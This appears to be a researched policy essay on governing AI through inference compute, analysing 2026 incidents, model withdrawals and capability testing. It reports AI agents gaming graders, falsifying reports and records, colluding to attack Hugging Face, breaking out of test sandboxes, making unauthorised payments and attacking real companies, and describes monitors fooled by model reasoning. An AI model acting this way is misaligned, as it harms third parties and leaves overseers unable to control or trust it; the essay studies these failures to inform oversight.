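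The agents strongly influenced one another. METR found that of 533 agents active on the board in the run-up to the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Some agents acted as recruiters, pressing others to risk failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. One agent stopped because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part, but only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did so, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). When agents influence one another this much, one agent leaving its task can make hundreds of others more likely to do the same.

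OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also describes missing safeguards.

Some of the evidence points to training as a cause. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed their environment for hidden files and grading code, and the training reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained the model to improve persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. A developer whose pretraining was capped would have a strong reason to train these two abilities, because they help a model make use of more inference.

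Other evidence suggests that long runs on bad tasks contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort drove most of the incident, and that some turned to riskier strategies as their reasoning effort increased.

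The setup also affected the model's behavior, because OpenAI had left out the instructions and controls it uses in ordinary products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

A group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki in much the same way earlier in the year, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

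### The 19 cases OpenAI published

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. Six cases that it published on 16 September came from training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes and invent data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

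In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Its chain of thought included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the money. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

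The hospital case gives some support to the idea that training contributed to the behavior, because the model grading the work did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sees reason to believe that OpenAI's agents had been rewarded for cheating successfully. The published details also suggest that the agents' setup contributed, because OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. They provide much less evidence about whether the length of the runs mattered.

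The 19 cases aren't enough to estimate p, because OpenAI has not published how many steps its agents took in total and found many of the cases only after it began looking harder. Outside lists can also miss cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports and warns that much worse incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests and eventually found four incidents, involving seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Claude's task in every test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of hidden data. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

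| Model | What it did | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | found a route to the real internet early in the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | took user data from a real company and deleted records | failed for about 1,800 actions to solve the task on the intended target |
| Internal research model | broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | its target shut down automatically after 24 hours |
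| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | gained control of an outside system and read personal information | accidentally broke its target and could not quit |

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents known at the time as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blames two forms of misalignment as well as the configuration error: biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

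Mythos 5 provides the strongest evidence of bias. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified the systems as real for only 1% of its actions. More realistic evidence led the model to acknowledge more often that the internet might be real, but did not significantly change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with a live public system stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

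Anthropic still believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents. But this kind of behavior can occur without a faulty connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The incidents also show that real failures can be far from independent. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which an agent had attacked real organisations. Four of the six were repetitions of a single test, and the same company was attacked in all four.

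### Whether failures grow with length

Anthropic measured how a run's history affects its next step by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder about which systems the model was allowed to touch. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

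The model also became less likely to acknowledge possible harm. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. About 180 actions later, the figure was around 15%, and it later fell almost to zero. It rose to about 40% after the software condensed the model's working record into a summary for the second time. This suggests that the record's contents mattered more than how long the model had been running. If so, a developer might be able to reduce the risk by restarting agents with a fresh account of their task and its limits.

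Both results support the version of the step model in which p rises during a run, but they come from very few transcripts, which Anthropic chose because something had gone wrong in them.

Recovery can also depend on earlier steps. The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about two-thirds of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

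*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader experiment on the kinds of failures that long runs produce. The researchers ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the errors into bias, which recurs from run to run, as when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance, which changes between runs. Variance's share of the total error, which they call "incoherence", grew as models reasoned for longer and took more actions. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

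This finding is about the form failures take, not how often they occur. The form matters because a developer can often deal with inconsistent answers by running the model several times and comparing the results, but comparing runs does not help if one of them has already deleted a company's records.

The July attack only partly resembled an accident. The agents got in each other's way and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. But hundreds of them shared the goal of satisfying the grader throughout the attack. Contact between agents may have made their failures more consistent than those of models tested separately.

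None of this evidence cleanly separates the effect of a run's length from the effect of the task's difficulty. Agents that succeed usually finish early, so hard or impossible tasks are overrepresented among the longest runs. A better experiment would give the same model the same tasks with different limits on the number of steps, include some impossible tasks, and count serious departures per step as well as per run.

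### Training, length and faulty setup

The best evidence that training affects this behavior comes from comparing models in the same situation. Anthropic built a simulated version of its failed tests and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face scenario, none of eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack its rewards carried it out in 38% of runs.

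These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models were correct when they concluded that the setting was simulated. The differences between models are more informative. The setup alone can't easily explain them, and they support the concern that RL on flawed tasks can lead to wider misconduct.

Training can also reduce misalignment. Some of Anthropic's training tasks reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed. The company left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with more such tasks scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

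The setup also had a large effect, especially when the task was impossible. Early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Developers can provide this option with little effort, whether or not pretraining is capped.

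In the July attack, RL had made the model persistent, the long runs gave it time to find an opening, and the flawed test environment contained one. Better training, a tighter limit on effort or a secure environment might each have prevented most of the harm, so it would be a mistake to divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100. A cap that pushed developers toward persistent models and longer runs would strengthen the first two causes together, and developers would then have to rely more on secure environments.

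OpenAI's decisions are partly responsible, but the problem is not limited to OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He points to similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. He is more concerned that equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage.

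### More records and more chances to intervene

Long runs have a safety advantage, because when an agent needs thousands of steps to cause harm, its developer has a chance to notice at each one. By the step formula, a monitor with an independent 5% chance of catching each of 100 suspicious steps has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one.

The July attack supports this argument. Agents used the main message board for more than two days before the attack began. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running such monitors on these tests. It now requires them whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation, and expects staff to pause a run if they cannot quickly rule out a severe alert.

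But a monitor's mistakes may be as closely linked to one another as the agent's. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%, even though reading a model's reasoning usually makes misconduct easier to catch. Another Anthropic safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions before they happen, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's.

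The records can also be too long for people to read, and agents can tamper with them. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts with the help of AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. The examples METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

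Even a clear warning helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board, and the company restarted the tests within days.

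## Whether capability bought with inference can be monitored and withdrawn

Capability that depends on heavy inference might be easier to withdraw than capability stored in a model's parameters, which stays with anyone who has a copy of them. If an ability needs a lot of compute on every task, cutting off the compute removes it. Data centre operators can also see compute use on that scale, so they would know when to cut it off.

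The claim that capability gained through inference can be monitored and withdrawn holds up well for mass use of a model that a company hosts, but badly for a state or criminal group that has its own copy and needs only a few answers.

### What a stolen or open copy is worth

At one byte per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A developer that publishes such a file cannot recall the copies. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b this way in August 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run them on classified computers with no outside connection, without having a relationship with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy.

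Ord argues that inference scaling makes copies of a model's weights less important, because a thief still has to pay for the inference. So do people who download an open-weight model. If the model had gained all its ability from pretraining instead, its developer would already have paid for most of that ability.

He put this more strongly in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the February 2025 version of his essay, than he did that October. In February he wrote that inference scaling would reduce the value of securing a model's parameters, and that open-weight models could become "much less valuable" to users and also less dangerous. In October he wrote that it would only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing parameters and the benefits and risks of open-weight models. The October version also added his warning that inference scaling lets more models reach the level required by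 people who need only a few dangerous answers. The February version mentioned heavy inference on a few important tasks, but only as a problem for compute thresholds.

The later wording is easier to defend. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $155 million, and a task with heavy inference costs about 5.4 cents. What a thief saves by not having to train the model depends almost entirely on how many tasks the thief wants to run:

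| Tasks | Inference bill | Share of total cost avoided by theft |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | $54,000 | more than 99.9% |
| 10^9 | $54 million | 74% |
| 10^11 | $5.4 billion | 3% |

Ord's argument holds for a thief who wants to compete with a mass service, but an intelligence agency with a million targets would save nearly all of the cost by stealing the model. The February version added that theft was less worrying because the cost of training a GPT-4-level model was falling about fourfold a year. After a year, a thief with a million tasks would save about $39 million instead of $155 million, but that is still more than 99% of the cost.

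*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about open-weight models. Extra inference lets smaller models match larger ones, which narrows the gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones. Malicious users may then switch to an open-weight model instead of trying to bypass a closed model's safeguards.

Ord and *Comprehensive AI governance* disagree largely because they make different comparisons. Ord compares an open-weight model that needs heavy inference with an equally capable one that does not, and the first is clearly less useful. *Comprehensive AI governance* compares the same open-weight model with and without the option of heavy inference, and the option clearly makes it more dangerous. The second comparison seems more relevant to a pretraining cap, because the cap would hold back the leading companies'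 base models while open-weight developers caught up.

### What a cut in compute removes

Suppose a model's success rate rises by g percentage points with each tenfold increase in its inference budget. If someone then cuts the budget by a factor of k:

loss in success rate = g × log₁₀(k)

A hundredfold cut therefore removes 2g points. In OpenAI's chart for o1, g was about 30, so this cut would take the score from 80% back to 20%. This is a large loss, but 20% may be enough for a task that the user can check and repeat.

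The effect of the cut also wears off. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, progress undoes a k-fold cut after log(k) ÷ log(r) years. With a tenfold annual fall, the score returns to 80% after two years. With a fivefold fall, the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate, this takes just under three years. To hold the score at 20% in the tenfold case, a regulator would have to cut the budget tenfold again every year, which would leave the user with a ten-thousandth of the original budget after two years.

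This progress helps a restricted user only if they can get the newer models and methods. A thief with an old copy of a model could run it with better software but would miss improvements in training, unless open-weight developers published models that included them.

The example assumes that the cut applies to every task, but an agency that loses 99% of its chips can still run 1% of its tasks with the full budget for each. If it had planned to search a million pieces of software for flaws, it could search the 10,000 most important ones as thoroughly as planned, or search all million over a period 100 times as long. A cut in total compute therefore reduces the amount of work much more reliably than it reduces the quality of the best work. To reduce quality, someone has to limit the compute for each task, which a company that serves a model can do but a country that only stops selling chips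 cannot.

Cutting off compute also doesn't take away results that a user already has. If an agent found a flaw in a hospital's software last month, its user still knows about the flaw after losing access. A developer that has distilled long reasoning into a new model no longer needs the inference that first produced the ability.

### What an operator can see

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, drawing on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. He finds that 15 of them already have some commercial technology behind them. The companies can see a lot about the use of models they host:

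| Information about a request | What the companies have |
|---|---|
| Tokens | All four count and bill them |
| Reasoning tokens | All four can count them separately from the answer |
| Location | Usually the region that served the request, not the physical chip |
| Customer | A verified account, with logs that link it to requests |
| Type of work, inferred from which parts of the model are active | Some models generate this data, but no company reports it |
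| Energy | No company offers a figure for each request |

An operator would easily notice a customer that suddenly used a hundred times as many reasoning tokens. To find out why, it would have to examine the requests themselves, which intrudes much more on privacy than counting tokens. It can also only examine requests it has kept. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its model Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, a change it said had real drawbacks with customers.

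Operators can also restrict or withdraw access. The three companies that Ansari studied most closely all limit how fast customers can send requests, and two offer a way to suspend or revoke a running deployment. But these controls work only if the operator cooperates and the user is not too capable. A determined user can spread requests over many accounts. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and most become ineffective when people run open-weight models on their own computers.

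A few valuable tasks may be too small for outsiders to notice. A hundred H100 chips running at a tenth of their peak speed could perform a million tasks of 10^16 FLOP each in about 12 days. A million long agent tasks of 10^19 FLOP each would be much easier to notice, since they would take 10,000 chips nearly four months at the same speed.

Those 10,000 chips would not have to be in one place, because an operator could divide independent inference tasks among 100 buildings with 100 chips each. In his October version, Ord adds that this is likely to weaken data-centre monitoring, export controls on chips and rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers. The claim that heavy inference is visible therefore holds only if someone can see all the sites, because the landlord of one building might see only a modest customer.

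### When a company withdraws its own model

Withdrawing a model is least disruptive before customers have it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behavior. OpenAI lost some sales and customers had to wait, but nobody lost a service they were using.

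Limited internal use offers a similar chance to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This example supports giving a few people access first, since outsiders did not yet depend on the model.

OpenAI's September pause was larger. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, though it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The wider pause became public on about 25 September, hours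 after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

The pause lasted about four weeks. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced stronger isolation for training and evaluation, which the company had tested by having its strongest models try to break out. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training.

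This episode is good evidence that a company can stop RL and inference, which a pretraining-only cap would leave unrestricted. The full pause came about five days after the incident, and most of the harm from it fell on OpenAI itself. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was arguing for shared limits at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise this, but the claim is plausible because its rivals did not have to stop with it.

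The weakness of this kind of withdrawal is that the company decides both when to stop and when it is safe to resume. OpenAI wanted additional safeguards before it would restart and judged for itself whether it had them. A company under more financial pressure could set a condition that is easier to meet.

Customers also make a company more reluctant to withdraw a model. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. In September 2026, when demand for GPT-6 Astra strained its computing capacity, OpenAI stopped selling new $200-a-month Pro subscriptions but left existing subscribers' access alone, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI上演“疯狂星期四”，四大发布，一个关停* (智东西, 2026). The report attributes the decision to Astra's popularity and to OpenAI's growing business with companies. Neither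 case was about safety, but both suggest that companies will make an effort to preserve existing users' access.

### When a government orders it

The fastest withdrawal of a widely used model was Anthropic's in June 2026. The company released Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. It disabled both models for every customer the same day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

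*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 began to return the next day, after a 19-day absence. New safeguards sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, and some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at ordinary biology and programming work.

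The directive cut off access quickly, but it affected Americans as well as the foreign nationals it targeted. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might let a company comply with a similar order without shutting out everyone, but they would require it to collect more personal information.

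The order may also have removed little capability. The dispute began when Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic said the bypass it reviewed had yielded only a few simple, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If that is right, a determined attacker could have switched models that evening, while ordinary customers lost whatever they had built around Fable 5. Withdrawing a dangerous ability would mean acting against every model that has it, including open-weight ones.

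The case shows that a government can get a hosted model switched off within hours, but this had little to do with inference scaling. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 because it had kept the parameters and ran the model for its customers, and it could have done the same if all of the model's ability had come from pretraining. Heavy inference adds a means of control mainly after a copy has left the developer's control, because whoever has the copy still needs chips to run that inference.

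It could also allow a milder restriction. Instead of disabling a hosted model, a government could order its operator to limit the reasoning allowed on each request. By the formula above, a tenfold cut would lower an 80% success rate to 50% on hard problems that benefit from long reasoning, while the answers to most people's short questions would hardly change. This would spare many users who depend on the model, though it would hurt doctors or engineers who relied on the longer reasoning. The limit would have to apply across accounts, so that users could not avoid it by sending the same problem many times.

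Governments may hesitate to use either power as more people depend on AI. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have strong reasons to develop their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. Each shutdown could therefore reduce the number of foreign users the next one would affect.

Sometimes the government is the user that needs restraining. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US government a version of its model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic's refusal could not prevent the government from using another company's model, or from running an open-weight model, which no supplier could withhold.

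A government that can order a shutdown may prefer not to, so a domestic power to withdraw inference does little to restrain a government that wants more of it. In September, after agreeing with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China, Condon reported.

| Case | Who decided | How quickly it took effect | How long it lasted | Who bore most of the cost |
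|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | At GPT-5's launch | Days, for paying users | Existing users |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US government | The same day | 19 days | Customers and Anthropic |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI | About five days after the incident | About four weeks | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Before release | Until a later version replaced it in November | OpenAI and waiting customers |

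### When states try to restrain each other

None of these cases involved a state cutting off a rival's own inference. The June directive comes closest, since it removed foreigners' access to models hosted by an American company. It could not have stopped a foreign government from running its own model on its own chips. Chip export controls would limit that government's future supply but leave it the chips it already had.

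Each party to a treaty would need a way to find out how the other uses its chips before it could demand that the other stop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one to intercept the data passing between them and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that rely on people could begin with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. The hardware methods could probably be evaded until engineers solve several open problems.

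Their proposals cover uses of thousands of chips for several months and deliberately exclude smaller ones. They would cover the million lengthy agent tasks described earlier, if inspectors could find all the chips, but not the 100 chips that could finish a million shorter tasks in 12 days. Lowering the limit far enough to cover those chips would bring universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses under international inspection.

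Detection alone does not stop forbidden work. Some monitoring equipment could double as a remote off switch, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it, but choosing those parties is difficult. If every treaty member has to agree, the state accused of cheating can veto the shutdown. If a rival can act alone, it could disable another country's hospitals, banks and defences along with the forbidden work. A majority vote would avoid both problems in principle, but a major power would have to trust other members with a switch for its own data centres.

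Without such a switch, each state would have to turn off its own chips when its rivals objected. The main pressure to comply would be the threat of retaliation, such as rivals withholding chips or abandoning the pretraining cap. Either response could take months to have much effect, and a small project would be finished long before then.

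## Capability tests run at too small an inference budget

People can withhold or withdraw a dangerous ability only if they know the model has it, so leading developers test for such abilities before release. A developer picks an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and sets a threshold score on a test of it. If the model scores above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as request filters or tighter security around the model's parameters, or delays the release.

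The tester also has to decide how much inference the model may use on each task. This choice would matter more if only pretraining were capped, because developers would put more effort into models that perform better the longer they run.

### One point on a curve

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks when it can use 10 million tokens on each, and every tenfold increase in tokens adds 15 percentage points. The developer has decided that a score of 50% would call for much stronger safeguards. The model scores well below that at 10 million tokens per task but reaches it at 1 billion.

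In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that its attempts at hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. This suggests a price of roughly $0.20 to $1.20 per million tokens.

| Tokens per task | Tasks solved | Cost of one attempt | Cost of testing 100 tasks five times each |
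|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20% | $2–12 | $1,000–6,000 |
| 100 million | 35% | $20–120 | $10,000–60,000 |
| 1 billion | 50% | $200–1,200 | $100,000–600,000 |

Testers who want a reliable score must pay to run the model on a whole set of tasks, so a wealthy user, or even a moderately funded criminal, who needs only one attempt at one target could afford a larger budget for it than the testers ever tried. Running the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model for a billion tokens takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/45,000 of its pretraining compute, and none of this counts toward any training threshold.

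With g again as the gain per tenfold increase, the budget at which a model reaches the line is:

tested budget × 10^((line − score) ÷ g)

The model in the example would reach 50% at about 320 million tokens with a g of 20, and at 10 billion with a g of 10. A test at 10 million tokens would give both versions the same score. Developers under a cap would also be trying to raise g, since RL teaches models to make better use of long reasoning.

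The calculation assumes one long attempt at each task. If a score of 20% means that the model has a one-in-five chance on every task, four separate attempts of 10 million tokens would solve 59% of them, using only 40 million tokens per task. If the model instead always solves the same fifth of the tasks, more attempts would not raise the score. A developer that sets a threshold at 50% therefore needs to say how many attempts the model gets at each task.

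### What larger budgets revealed

AISI ran the March study with the security company Irregular, and both used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, and models released in November 2025 gained more than older ones. AISI gave the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 18 points per tenfold increase, close to the rate in the example above.

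AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how the inference budget affects a model's time horizon, which here is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI, so the 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation.

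AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

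The budget also affects how fast progress seems. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that used small-budget tests to judge whether a pretraining cap was working could therefore conclude that progress had slowed when the tests had only failed to measure it.

The effect varies by field. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, tested six models on five public tests with much more than the usual budget. To adjust for how much the budget grew, the last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases.

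| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
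| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores barely rose, but the budget also grew little, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

The results also depended on whether the model got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget added 15.5 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they did not. Testers should probably give a model the same feedback a real user would have. A hacker would get that feedback immediately, but someone asking for help with a pathogen might wait weeks for a laboratory result.

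METR (2026) suggests reporting a single raw score where a larger inference budget hardly changes it, and using a measure that accounts for inference where it does. A score can also stay flat as the budget grows because the tasks are too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite with only 2.5 million tokens, so AISI needed harder tests more than larger budgets.

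### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on its hardest test so far, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who also gives the costs:

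| OpenAI model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to lecture slides from Stanford, safety evaluations usually cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. If AISI had limited each attempt to $100, it would have stopped at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs before they succeeded, and the model's score would have fallen from 100% to 50% or less.

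The test conditions made the task easier in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might well notice an intruder that needs 15 hours. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. Switching them off is the right choice for measuring what a model is capable of, since a thief who copied the parameters could try to remove the safeguards.

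This is strong evidence that the ability exists and is cheap to use, but weaker evidence of how much it would cost to break into a defended company. It also doesn't show that inference alone would bring an older model to the same level. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and its failures don't show whether a much larger budget would have helped.

### Gains that come from outside the model

A model can also exceed its test score because of what people build around it. The position paper on open-weight models and inference discussed in the previous section, by Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training. It divides them into three categories:

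- Inference gain comes from using more compute on a task. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate instructions, fine-tuning for a narrow purpose and software that coordinates several agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a software flaw that nobody had known about.
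- Asset gain comes from things that developers and testers lack, such as classified data, government expertise or military hardware.

Extra inference moves a user along the curve, while a better system or a secret dataset raises all of it. If someone wrote software that added 15 points at every budget, the model in the example would reach the 50% line at 100 million tokens instead of a billion. Such software spreads freely once its design is known. Asset gain is harder to test for, because the developer may never see the asset. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

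The paper considers the objection that the base model still limits what these methods can achieve, and it accepts that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. It replies that more people will be able to do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the upper limit on capability stays the same. Both points seem right, but a pretraining cap would help only with the upper limit.

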